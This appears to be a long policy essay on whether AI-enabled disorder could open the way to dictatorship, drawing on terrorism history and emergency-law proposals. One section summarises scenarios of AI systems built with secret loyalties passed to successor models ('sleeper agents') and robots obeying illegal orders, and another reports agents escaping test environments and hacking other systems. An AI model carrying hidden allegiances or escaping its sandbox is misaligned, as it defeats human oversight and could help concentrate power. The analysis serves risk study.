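A rough calculation shows how much the limit matters. Suppose a president's seizure of power depends on 20 commanders, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and a single refusal would ruin it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If autonomous weapons reduce the number of people needed to three, the chance rises to 73 per cent. Real commanders watch one another and often act together, so the exact figures mean little, but a plot that needs fewer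 willing people is generally safer for the plotter.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could help such a person. One is through AI systems that openly obey him. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. In another scenario, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that put his instructions first. Officials resign in protest, but the courts allow the replacement.

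The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might instruct its AI workers to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, including any the company later sold to the army. The researchers point out that experimenters have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

Exclusive access is closest to what exists now. A few executives or officials might keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into military systems. They would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. Security would be a natural reason to keep others out. The restricted programmes of 2026 are still far from giving a few people exclusive access, because hundreds of organisations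 use them and the public has a version of the same model.

Forethought says that these dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and that the first two also require armies and governments to use it. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but armies still consist of people, so for now a company that wanted to take over a country would have to persuade some of them to help.

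### Could emergency rule last longer?

A ruler who took power in an emergency might keep it much longer with AI than past rulers did. Obedient machines could give him the loyal force that revolutionary regimes had to build by fighting a war. Soldiers would also lose the influence that, in Svolik's model, they gain because the government needs them, though some of it might pass to the engineers who maintained the machines.

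Carvalho adds an economic reason. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared wealth and power partly because they feared riots and strikes, and paid for schools and hospitals partly because they needed healthy, educated workers. If machines did the work and put down the riots, a ruler would lose little by ignoring everyone else. Forethought goes further, arguing that a ruler could eventually replace even his closest allies and deploy AI systems to pursue his goals indefinitely, which would be lock-in.

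Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) give the best reply so far in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*. They argue that a government that uses AI to predict who will rebel will miss real opponents if it sets a high bar for suspicion. If it lowers the bar, it will punish many innocent people and make them angry.

Opponents are also rare, so most suspects would be innocent. The same would be true in mass arrests of suspected digital attackers. In one example, one person in 10,000 is a real threat, and a system that is 99 per cent accurate would flag about 100 innocent people for each real opponent it caught.

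A more accurate system could change this arithmetic. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would produce about one false alarm for every ten real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they think no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic, but their other reasons hold up better. People change their behaviour once they know what the system flags, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials also adjust the figures to please their superiors, so the system is trained on false data.

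China's pandemic controls illustrate the problem. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anger at such abuses and at the lockdowns grew, and that November people in several cities demonstrated with blank sheets of paper. The government soon abandoned most of its restrictions, though it also detained some protesters.

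Iran is a harder case for Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument. Its government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it, and the cameras did not prevent an enormous uprising in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

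Surveillance failed in Iran, but the regime survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot. A ruler with obedient machines would not need such men. He could also tolerate many more false alarms, because the citizens they anger would threaten him mainly if soldiers might join them or refuse to stop them. The calibration dilemma therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI will let rulers foresee every revolt, but much less reason to doubt that it could help them crush one.

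### What limits the companies

AI companies are badly placed to overthrow the state because they rely on it for their own safety. They have no police, courts or army, and the state can shut them down. Anthropic took two models offline within days of a government directive in June. AI companies also keep their computers in large buildings that they cannot defend against an army. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) mentions Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's data centres and describes a proposal by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation for the US government to protect AI companies as it protects power and water.

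But the proposal also rests on the claim that many public services already rely on a handful of models, so that one attack could disrupt several industries at once. A government whose services relied on a company's models would hesitate to shut that company down, even if it had the legal power to. In June the models had been available for only a few days, so few customers could have come to depend on them.

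Competition limits each company more directly. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell restricted models for security work, so a hospital that loses one supplier can apply to the other. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the most advanced AI so that nobody can use it to seize power. This protection would fail if one company got far ahead, if the companies agreed on whom to exclude, or if the government approved customers for all of them. The government came closest to doing that in June, when it controlled access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models at the same time.

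Open-weight models offer another way to avoid depending on frontier developers, since they are only about six or seven months behind frontier models in cybersecurity. A bank could run one on its own computers, and no company could switch it off. But attackers would have the same model. The bank can do without the frontier developers only if an equally good model is enough for defence. If it needs a better one, it will have to go back to them whenever a new open-weight model is released.

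Governments outside the United States can also restrain the companies, though at some cost to themselves. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the EU's AI law exempts this kind of testing as research. The Commission will also find it harder to ban an American model if European hospitals come to rely on such models for their security.

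A government is therefore more likely than a company to consolidate power. It already has soldiers, courts and a claim to obedience, and a frightened public would probably accept emergency measures more readily from a president than from a chief executive. It lacks the best AI, but it can contract with companies for it or order them to provide it. Carvalho most fears an authoritarian state that takes over the companies' power. Such a state would need only a few executives to cooperate.

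## Societies that endured long terrorism without dictatorship

Several democracies have endured decades of bombings and assassinations while parties kept competing for power and defeated governments left office. They are the best evidence against the idea that frightened people end up under a strongman. An even older test of that idea came in the late nineteenth century, when dynamite, a cheap and powerful new explosive, became available to almost anyone who wanted it.

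### The age of dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for use in mines, quarries and tunnels. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin compares today's digital tools to dynamite. She calls both open technologies, which private individuals can buy, adapt and spread through ordinary trade. Nuclear weapons are a closed technology, because they cost so much to develop that governments could keep sole control of them.

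Nobel tried to control dynamite with patents and his own factories, but imitators made as many as 125 varieties. Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) note in *Roundtable XII-14*, a discussion of Cronin's book *Power to the People*, that governments hesitated to restrict dynamite even after accidents and attacks because demand from mines and railways was so strong.

Between 1880 and 1914, anarchists attacked rulers, parliaments and crowds with bombs, guns and daggers. *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Richard Bach Jensen, 2009) counts at least 160 deaths and about 500 injuries in that period, excluding Russia, which is a small toll for 35 years. But including Russia, anarchists or former anarchists assassinated seven monarchs and heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912. Many attackers acted alone, and *The Pre-1914 Anarchist "Lone Wolf" Terrorist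 and Governmental Responses* (Jensen, 2014) examines how far this was the classic age of leaderless terrorism. Newspapers nevertheless attributed unrelated attacks to a worldwide conspiracy that did not exist, and many governments believed them.

Britain's Parliament passed a law on explosives in a day in April 1883, in response to Irish bombers, and Germany, Austria and Belgium passed similar laws over the next three years. At least 13 countries later passed laws aimed at anarchist violence. After an Italian anarchist killed the Empress of Austria in Switzerland in 1898, European governments met in Rome, where police chiefs agreed in secret sessions to exchange more information. In 1904 ten countries signed an agreement in St Petersburg on expelling anarchists and sharing information about them, but Britain, France, Italy and the United States did not sign.

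Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of Cronin's book, credits regulation with reducing bombings in Europe. In the United States, which failed to regulate explosives, anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. The vast majority of the 1,291 bombings Cronin studied happened within 150 miles of an explosives factory. Factories also tended to be near mines and industrial towns, where there were more angry workers, so proximity doesn't prove that supply caused the attacks. But a government trying to control dynamite could inspect the factories, whereas it has no equivalent place to inspect once people have downloaded an AI model.

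Jensen thinks politics did more than policing to end the attacks. In the 1890s the Italian government used military courts and detained anarchists without convicting them, and in 1900 an anarchist killed King Umberto. Giovanni Giolitti, who dominated the governments that followed, let workers organise and strike. He refused to pass special laws against anarchists and kept one would-be assassin's picture out of most newspapers, while the police built a network of informers abroad. By the First World War, anarchist terrorism had almost disappeared from Italian politics. It continued in Spain, where the police tortured prisoners and governments suppressed strikes.

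No western European government fell to a dictator because of these attacks before 1914. Between 1919 and 1923, however, gunmen working for employers and for anarchist unions murdered over 700 people in Barcelona, and in September 1923 the army commander there, General Miguel Primo de Rivera, seized power in Spain with the support of many local employers. A disastrous defeat in Morocco had also discredited the government, but the sequence still closely fits the argument that disorder opens the way to strongmen.

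### Four European democracies

Terrorism returned to western Europe at the end of the 1960s. The table gives approximate deaths in four countries. The British figure includes people killed by soldiers and police, while the Spanish and West German figures each count only the victims of one armed group.

| Country | Main years | Deaths | Deaths per million people | Emergency measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
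| United Kingdom | 1969–1998 | 3,500 | 60 | Internment without trial, courts without juries, direct rule of Northern Ireland from London |
| Spain (ETA) | 1968–2010 | 850 | 20 | Long detention without outside contact, trials in a special national court |
| Italy | 1969–early 1980s | 400 | 7 | Wider police powers to search and shoot, years of detention before trial |
| West Germany (Red Army Faction) | 1970–1998 | just over 30 | 0.5 | Political screening of public employees, a ban on contact between some prisoners and their lawyers |

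Most of the British deaths were in Northern Ireland, where the violence killed about 1 in 3,000 people in 1972 alone. Internment of suspected members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had begun the previous August, often based on poor intelligence, and the violence became much worse. In March 1972 the British government suspended Northern Ireland's parliament and began governing the region directly. People there lost much of their self-government, but an elected parliament could still dismiss the ministers who governed them. British voters removed the governing party in 1970, 1974, 1979 and 1997.

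In Italy, neo-fascists bombed banks, trains and crowds, hoping the public would blame the left and welcome an authoritarian government. Members of the secret services protected some of the bombers. On the left, the Red Brigades kidnapped the former prime minister Aldo Moro in March 1978 and murdered him 55 days later. The Communist Party, which many Italians feared, condemned the Red Brigades and helped keep the government in office. A month after Moro's murder, 76 per cent of voters chose to keep a harsh police law from 1975. But the neo-fascists' plan failed, and voters did not go on to elect an authoritarian.

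The Red Army Faction killed far fewer people, but West Germany responded by checking the political loyalty of about 3.5 million people who had, or wanted, public jobs, starting in 1972. Police also pioneered computer searches. In 1979 they guessed that terrorists renting flats under false names would pay their electricity bills in cash. They took a list of some 18,000 cash customers in Frankfurt and removed everyone whose name appeared in other official records. Two false names were left, one belonging to a drug dealer and the other to a wanted member of the group. The elected government controlled these checks and searches throughout, and parliament voted it out in 1982.

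Spain came closest to military rule. The dictator Francisco Franco had died in 1975, and many of his officers still served. ETA, which wanted an independent Basque country, killed more than 90 people in 1980, many of them soldiers and police. On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 Civil Guards held Spain's members of parliament at gunpoint, and a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders and then appeared on television in uniform to order the army to respect the constitution. The coup collapsed the next day, and huge crowds marched for democracy that week. If the king had hesitated, commanders who were waiting to see which side would win might have joined the plotters.

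### Colombia's popular president

Colombia suffered far more violence than any of these countries. Its truth commission estimated that the armed conflict killed at least 450,000 people between 1985 and 2018, or roughly 1 per cent of the population. Álvaro Uribe won the presidency in 2002 by promising to defeat the guerrillas. During his two terms, homicides fell by nearly half and kidnappings by about nine-tenths, and around 70 per cent of Colombians approved of him. He had already secured a constitutional amendment that let him serve a second term, and in 2009 Congress approved a referendum on allowing a third.

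The Constitutional Court voted seven to two in February 2010 to stop the referendum. Uribe's supporters had broken spending limits while collecting signatures, and Congress had changed the question after people signed it. The judges also objected that another four years would let one president choose too many of the officials meant to check him. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

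The political scientist Laura Gamboa argues that the opposition's strategy made this possible. Uribe's opponents stayed in Congress, delayed his bills and documented irregularities, which later gave the judges grounds to act. In Venezuela, opponents of Hugo Chávez supported a coup in 2002 and boycotted the legislative election of 2005. Chávez used the failed coup as an excuse to purge the army, and the boycott left his allies with every seat. He also began with more control over his country's institutions, so strategy can't explain the whole difference. But Uribe's opponents still had an independent court to appeal to, which Salvadorans had lost before their state of emergency began.

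Aziz Huq, writing in the *Journal of Democracy*, summarises a study of democracies that declined steeply and then recovered, which found that unelected officials could play a pivotal role. Colombia's judges and Spain's king both fit that finding, and neither needed the public to stop being afraid before they could act.

### Uruguay, Argentina and Turkey

Uruguay had one of Latin America's longest democratic traditions when the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla movement, began robbing banks and kidnapping officials in the 1960s. After more than 100 of them escaped from prison in September 1971, the president put the armed forces in charge of fighting them. Parliament declared a state of internal war in April 1972. By the end of that year the army had killed or captured most of the guerrillas.

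The army then turned on the politicians. Officers had investigated corruption while questioning prisoners and had come to see the parties as partly to blame for the country's problems. In February 1973 they forced President Juan María Bordaberry to give them a formal role in government. In June he dissolved parliament with their support, after it refused to let them prosecute a senator they accused of helping the guerrillas. The dictatorship lasted until 1985. The Tupamaros were largely beaten before it began, so fear of them explains how the army gained its power better than it explains the final takeover.

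In Argentina, both the left and the right carried out attacks. *Terrorism, Civil Liberties, and Political Rights* (Hunter, 2016) reports 5 deaths from terrorism in 1972 and 123 in 1975. In March 1976 the armed forces overthrew President Isabel Perón, promising order, and an account that Hunter quotes describes relief across the country, even in her own party. The junta then murdered thousands of people. Terrorism gave the military a good opportunity to seize power, but inflation was also out of control, and the army had already overthrown five governments since 1930.

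Hunter's figure for 1975 is about 1 death for every 210,000 Argentines, which probably leaves out many killings by right-wing death squads. Even if the true rate was ten times higher, people in Northern Ireland had been several times more likely to be killed in 1972. The level of violence alone evidently does not determine whether a democracy survives.

Turkey fits the disorder argument better than either South American case. Fighting between left and right killed about 5,000 people in roughly the two years before the generals took over in September 1980. The killings dropped sharply almost at once. In 1982, 91 per cent of voters approved the generals' constitution, although the generals had banned campaigning against it.

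In *Terrorism and Democratic Stability*, the political scientist Jennifer Holmes compares Uruguay, Peru and Spain, and argues that understanding what terrorism does to a democracy requires studying the state's response as well. She argues that terrorist violence and state repression each undermine the state's two basic purposes, which are to keep people secure and to hold them together as a community. Citizens in Uruguay and Peru faced violence from both terrorists and the state, and lost confidence in their democracies. Spain's government was less repressive, and Spaniards remained loyal to their democracy.

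Three countries are too few to settle the question, and governments may repress more because they are already in greater danger. McIntyre (2003), reviewing Holmes's book in *Terrorism And Democratic Stability*, objects that Holmes may underestimate how willing the Spanish state was to use repression and how far Spaniards tolerated the killing of ETA members. He also suggests that being in western Europe restrained Spain's coup plotters in 1981, whereas South America had many right-wing dictators.

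### Averages across many countries

Hunter tested the effect of terrorism on political rights and civil liberties in 48 democracies between 1971 and 2007, using scores that run from 1 (most free) to 7. More attacks in one year were associated with weaker rights the next. With 598 attacks in a year, the most in his data, the predicted chance of the best score for political rights was 41 percentage points lower than with none, and the chance of the second-best score was 41 points higher.

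Hunter seems to be mistaken in reading these figures as evidence that rights grew stronger in the freest democracies. The figures are changes in the chance of receiving each score, so a lower chance of the best score means weaker rights. His results therefore don't show that the freest countries are immune, but they do suggest that even an extreme number of attacks typically worsens a democracy's score by one step, far short of dictatorship. The average in his data was only 24 attacks a year.

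Weakening democracy may also appear to reduce terrorism. *The Ambivalent Effect of Autocratization on Domestic Terrorism* (Lott, Croissant and Trinn, 2023) studied 182 countries from 1970 to 2020. It found that democracies that became less democratic had about 20 fewer attacks three to five years later than they would otherwise have had. One explanation is that restricting speech and association also makes it harder for terrorists to organise. An elected leader could cite such a fall as proof that his methods were right.

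However, the apparent benefit may not last. When countries that were already autocracies became harsher, Lott and colleagues found 10 to 14 more attacks over the next two years or so, which they attribute to the grievances that repression creates. Magen (2018), in *Fighting Terrorism*, found that between 2002 and 2016 terrorism killed an average of 6.7 people a year in each liberal democracy, 57.2 in each closed autocracy, and 470.4 in each autocracy that holds multiparty elections. Liberal democracies are generally richer and have fewer civil wars, so their institutions don't explain the whole difference, but giving up democracy is not a reliable way to become safer.

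Attacks don't reliably entrench elected leaders either. Using data from 1970 to 2015, Adam and Tsavou found that terrorism had no robust effect on how long leaders of democracies stayed in power.

### The price of survival

In 1971 British interrogators hooded 14 interned men, made them stand against walls for hours, played loud noise, and deprived them of sleep, food and drink. The European Commission of Human Rights called this torture in 1976, but two years later the European Court of Human Rights called it inhuman and degrading treatment, not torture. British courts also wrongly convicted six men of the 1974 Birmingham pub bombings, and the men spent 16 years in prison.

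In Spain, officials organised and paid for death squads known as GAL, which killed 27 people between 1983 and 1987, several of whom had nothing to do with ETA. Spanish courts sent a former interior minister to prison for his part in a GAL kidnapping. Under Uribe, Colombian soldiers murdered civilians and presented the bodies as guerrillas killed in combat. The country's special peace court has put the number of these murders at 6,402 or more between 2002 and 2008. Colombia's intelligence service also spied on judges and journalists.

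Emergency laws often lasted much longer than the governments that passed them. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act as a temporary measure within days of the Birmingham bombings, then kept renewing or replacing it until 2000, when it passed a permanent law. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks and made most of its temporary surveillance powers permanent in 2006. France ended a two-year state of emergency in November 2017, but only after writing several of its powers into ordinary law.

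Courts and legislatures later cut back some counter-terrorism powers, though this took years. In 2004 Britain's highest court ruled against a law that let the government hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, and Parliament replaced detention with restrictions such as curfews. In the US, the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress ended the programme in 2015, but only after a leak led newspapers to expose it in 2013.

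Avoiding dictatorship is therefore a low bar. It is the right test of whether disorder leads to rule by one unchecked actor, but states that passed it still hooded prisoners in Belfast and shot young men in Colombia to raise a body count. The test also misses partial democratic decline. In *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq notes that complete reversions to authoritarian rule are rare, but that substantial partial declines are "surprisingly common".

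Huq considers three ways in which terrorism might cause such a decline: emergency powers, a growing apparatus of repression, and populist politics hostile to opposition. He tentatively thinks the second and third are more dangerous than the first. A surveillance agency can obey the law for 20 years and then come under a president who wants to use it against opponents. In the roundtable, Deborah Avant makes a related criticism, arguing that Cronin's case for regulation treats the state mainly as a source of order, although new technology also helps states do harm.

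### Attacks that are constant, anonymous and everywhere

The democracies that survived had some advantages over those that fell, but few were essential. Wealth helped Britain and West Germany pay for police, repairs and compensation, but Colombia survived without it. Uruguay became a dictatorship despite its long democratic tradition. A military government would have ended Spain's hopes of joining the European Community, which admitted only democracies. But Turkey already belonged to NATO and the Council of Europe when its generals took over.

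Civilian command of the army mattered more. British soldiers patrolled Northern Ireland for decades under orders from ministers, and Italy and West Germany relied mainly on police and judges. Uruguay's government, by contrast, let the army run its own campaign. Courts and parties mattered too, because they gave people angry with the government a way to change it and allowed rival parties in Italy and Spain to cooperate.

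Violence in Europe also left most of the state untouched. Northern Ireland had about 3 per cent of the United Kingdom's population, so ministers in London could take over its failing regional government while ordinary life continued elsewhere. This arrangement survived even though police recorded more than 16,000 bombings and attempted bombings in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 2003, an average of more than one a day. But if AI-assisted attacks disrupted hospitals, banks and ministries all over a country, the government would have no calm region from which to help the rest.

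Foreign pressure to stay democratic would probably weaken as well. The European Community could demand democracy from Spain because its own members were fairly secure. Governments facing the same emergency at home might excuse one another's measures, especially if they were using similar ones. Wealth might both help and hurt, since rich countries can afford better defences but also depend more on computers.

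Anonymous attacks would make the violence harder to stop. Britain could negotiate with the IRA's political allies, and the IRA could order its members to stop. A government could not negotiate a ceasefire with thousands of unconnected people using the same software. Judges would also have few defendants to try. Police might find some attackers by matching records, as in Frankfurt, but only by searching the data of many innocent people.

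Barcelona is a small precedent. Bombs exploded there for years before the First World War, but they did not bring a dictator to power. Primo de Rivera's coup came years later, after open gang warfare and a military disaster. During the bombings, often nobody knew who had planted the bombs or why, and the governor came to trust an informer, Joan Rull, who promised to help find them. In 1907 the police arrested Rull for planting some of them himself, and the state later executed him. When nobody can identify the attackers, a government may depend on people who claim special knowledge and have reasons to prolong the danger.

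Attackers' anonymity hinders courts less in restraining a ruler than in punishing the attackers. Colombia's judges could find that Uribe's supporters had broken the rules without knowing who had planted a bomb. Civilian control of the army could also survive, because soldiers are of little use against attacks from a distance, so governments would have less reason to put them in charge of the response.

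No democracy has tested these limits under constant, anonymous attacks across its whole territory. *The Impact of Terrorism on Democratic Support in Africa* (2025) notes that most research covers isolated attacks in stable democracies and little is known about persistent violence where institutions are weak. Northern Ireland comes closest on frequency, Barcelona on anonymity and Colombia on scale, but none combined all three.

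## Ways to keep disorder from becoming an opening

People who fear that disorder will lead to dictatorship recommend opposite policies. Some want to prevent most people from getting dangerous AI, so that the disorder never starts. Others want to spread AI along with better defences, so that nobody has a monopoly on protection. Legal scholars have separately studied how a frightened country can act quickly and still get its liberties back. Between them, these measures could break any of the argument's five links.

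| Measure | Link it could break |
|---|---|
| Restricting access to dangerous AI | Serious disorder occurs |
| Better defences, ready before attackers get new tools | Serious disorder occurs |
| Backups for essential services and honest public reports | Disorder creates demand for order |
| Several independent suppliers of AI defence | One actor can supply order |
| Votes, courts and opposition oversight during emergencies | Institutions fail to limit that actor |
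| Emergency powers that expire | Its rule outlasts the emergency |

### Keeping dangerous AI scarce

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most far-reaching case for control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. His hypothetical example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

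Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

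General protection would therefore require much stronger global governance and preventive policing. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings, and officers can send a drone or a police unit if something looks suspicious. He estimates that watching everyone on Earth would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

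Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not say whether such a system would be desirable overall. He warns of "turnkey totalitarianism" and of a world government that might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he thinks that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. So a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might be less dangerous than one governments built in a panic. He suggests designing any such system to run only with the permission of several independent bodies.

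This reasoning builds on much of the disorder argument to justify surveillance in advance. Whether it works depends on how safe the early system would be. If each of the five links has a probability of 80 per cent, the chance of the whole sequence is about 33 per cent, and halving the chance of disorder lowers it to 16 per cent. But a separate 20 per cent chance that a ruler would use the surveillance system to seize power would bring the total risk back to 33 per cent.

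The attacks of autumn 2026 were also far below Bostrom's threshold. In an early reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and stressed the dangers of relying too much on governance.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a narrower kind of control. Their nonproliferation strategy would track advanced chips, protect the trained parameters of dangerous models from theft, and build in safeguards that make models refuse to help attackers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts the danger but doubts that the strategy could work for long. Governments can find the enormous computing clusters that the most advanced systems at any moment need. But a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack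 a power grid, gets cheaper to build every year.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring a few enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would similarly become more invasive and less effective. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that once people can run a capable model on their own hardware, nobody else can see what they use it for.

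As Carvalho warned, restriction could also shield the leading companies from competition and so produce the concentrated power it was supposed to prevent. Those companies could profit from public fear, so outsiders would have good reason to check the companies' claims about the danger.

### Spreading AI and strengthening defences

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that restricting AI to a few models creates single points of failure. If thousands of organisations rely on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. They would rather have early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and AI tools widely available to defenders.

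Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, points to the history of computer security. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years. Defenders adopted them and had the advantage of better access to their own systems. The US government, meanwhile, restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later abandoned most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

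Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls a similar policy defensive acceleration. In essays from 2023 and 2025, he argued for speeding up work on technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. If public buildings filter viruses out of the air, for example, a government has less need to watch every biologist.

Buterin also described an emergency brake in case this was not enough. Large AI computers would stop unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The same permission would cover every machine, so the bodies could not switch off a critic's computers and leave a friend's running.

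The weakness of resilience is that defences may arrive too late. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that early internet attacks overwhelmed defences for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also admit that the US government is bad at the necessary work, which takes new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily. They think that if governments neglect resilience, policymakers will be forced into harsher and less effective measures, which is close to the argument that disorder opens the way to concentrated power.

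### Using the delay before a capability spreads

Restriction and resilience can also work together. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats adaptation as a complement to controls on how AI spreads. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

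Suppose the buffer for a new hacking ability is 26 weeks, roughly the lag Epoch AI measured in October. A country wants to protect 600 hospitals and water companies. Officials need eight weeks to test the new model, arrange access and train staff. They can then secure 20 organisations a week, or 360 in the remaining 18 weeks. The other 240 are still exposed when attackers get a similar model, and securing them takes another 12 weeks.

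Halving the buffer to 13 weeks would leave officials only five weeks of useful work. They would secure 100 organisations, more than 70 per cent fewer than with the full buffer. This is a realistic worry, because Kapoor and Narayanan say the gap between the best models and publicly available ones is "at most a few months".

To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay open releases for a limited time and that researchers get better at forecasting dangerous abilities. In the example, either a 12-week delay or a reliable forecast 12 weeks earlier would let officials finish in time. They could also begin by securing the hospitals that treat the most emergency patients. Some useful preparations don't involve AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic or planning how to restore services after an attack.

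Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short, especially if several dangers arrive at once. Somebody also has to decide which defenders get early access, a choice the companies and the US government already make. A temporary delay could become permanent control if officials extended it whenever a new model appeared. That would be harder if each delay had an end date set in advance and officials had to justify any extension in public.

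### Emergency powers that run out

Politicians may try to use emergency powers before any disaster happens. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of AI could make this seem normal. In *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Gioino (2026) describes how Sanders, a US senator who wants to pause advanced AI, declared the emergency in December although only the president has that power.

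The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman wrote *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) after the September 2001 attacks. He thought that terrorists could not destroy a stable Western democracy, but that a panicked public would accept new restrictions after each attack. A government therefore needs temporary powers to reassure people and prevent a second strike, but it is difficult to make sure the government gives them up.

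Ackerman would let the executive act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two if it is not. After that, the emergency continues only if legislators vote for it, and they need a larger majority each time. The table applies his rule to a 200-seat legislature in which the governing party has 116 seats.

| Vote | Time since the attack | Votes needed | Needed from other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
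| First (majority) | 2 weeks | 101 | 0 |
| Second (60 per cent) | 2½ months | 120 | 4 |
| Third (70 per cent) | 4½ months | 140 | 24 |
| Fourth and later (80 per cent) | 6½ months, then every 2 months | 160 | 44 |

Under Ackerman's proposal, the governing party can start an emergency alone but needs other parties' votes after two and a half months. By the fourth vote, it needs more than half of the opposition. Ackerman expects this to make the government more careful from the start, because it will soon depend on people it might otherwise mistreat. After an emergency ends, the majority needed for a new one falls in the same two-month steps, so a government can't avoid the fourth vote's requirement by letting the emergency lapse and immediately declaring another.

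He also wants the politicians who judge the emergency to be different from those who run it. Opposition members would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and see all the government's documents immediately. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing majority would choose the one it objected to least. After the emergency, another opposition-led committee would investigate how the government had used its powers.

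Ackerman designed these rules for occasional attacks, and he concedes that no legal structure will protect liberty if attacks become too frequent. Under constant AI-assisted attacks, four-fifths of legislators might vote to renew emergency powers every time. Besides preventing damage, good defences would therefore help emergency law work, because they would leave enough quiet months for legislators to vote against renewal.

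### Whether such rules hold

Ackerman drew partly on the Roman Republic, where a consul could appoint a dictator for up to six months but could not appoint himself. He counts about ninety dictators in three centuries, none of whom stayed past his term. But the rule failed once generals had armies loyal to them personally. Sulla became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

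Colombia offers better modern evidence. Governments there ruled under a state of siege for much of the time between 1949 and 1991. A new constitution then limited emergencies over internal unrest to 90 days, with two possible extensions, and required the Constitutional Court to review every declaration. The court struck down President Ernesto Samper's declaration in 1995. In 2003, it struck down President Álvaro Uribe's second extension, even though the country was at war and Uribe was very popular.

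Governments can also obey the limits in an emergency clause and then get similar powers another way. Poland's constitution allows only one extension of a state of emergency, for up to 60 days. Ackerman warned in 2004 that such a rigid limit would invite lawlessness if the danger continued. In 2021 the government declared an emergency on the border with Belarus and extended it once. When the extension ran out, parliament changed an ordinary law so that the interior minister could keep people out of the border zone.

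South Africa's constitution has a simpler version of Ackerman's rule. Parliament can extend a state of emergency once by simple majority, but further extensions need 60 per cent. During the pandemic the government instead used a disaster law, under which a minister renewed the measures month by month for about two years. Limits would be harder to avoid if they applied to particular powers, such as detention without trial, whichever law a government used.

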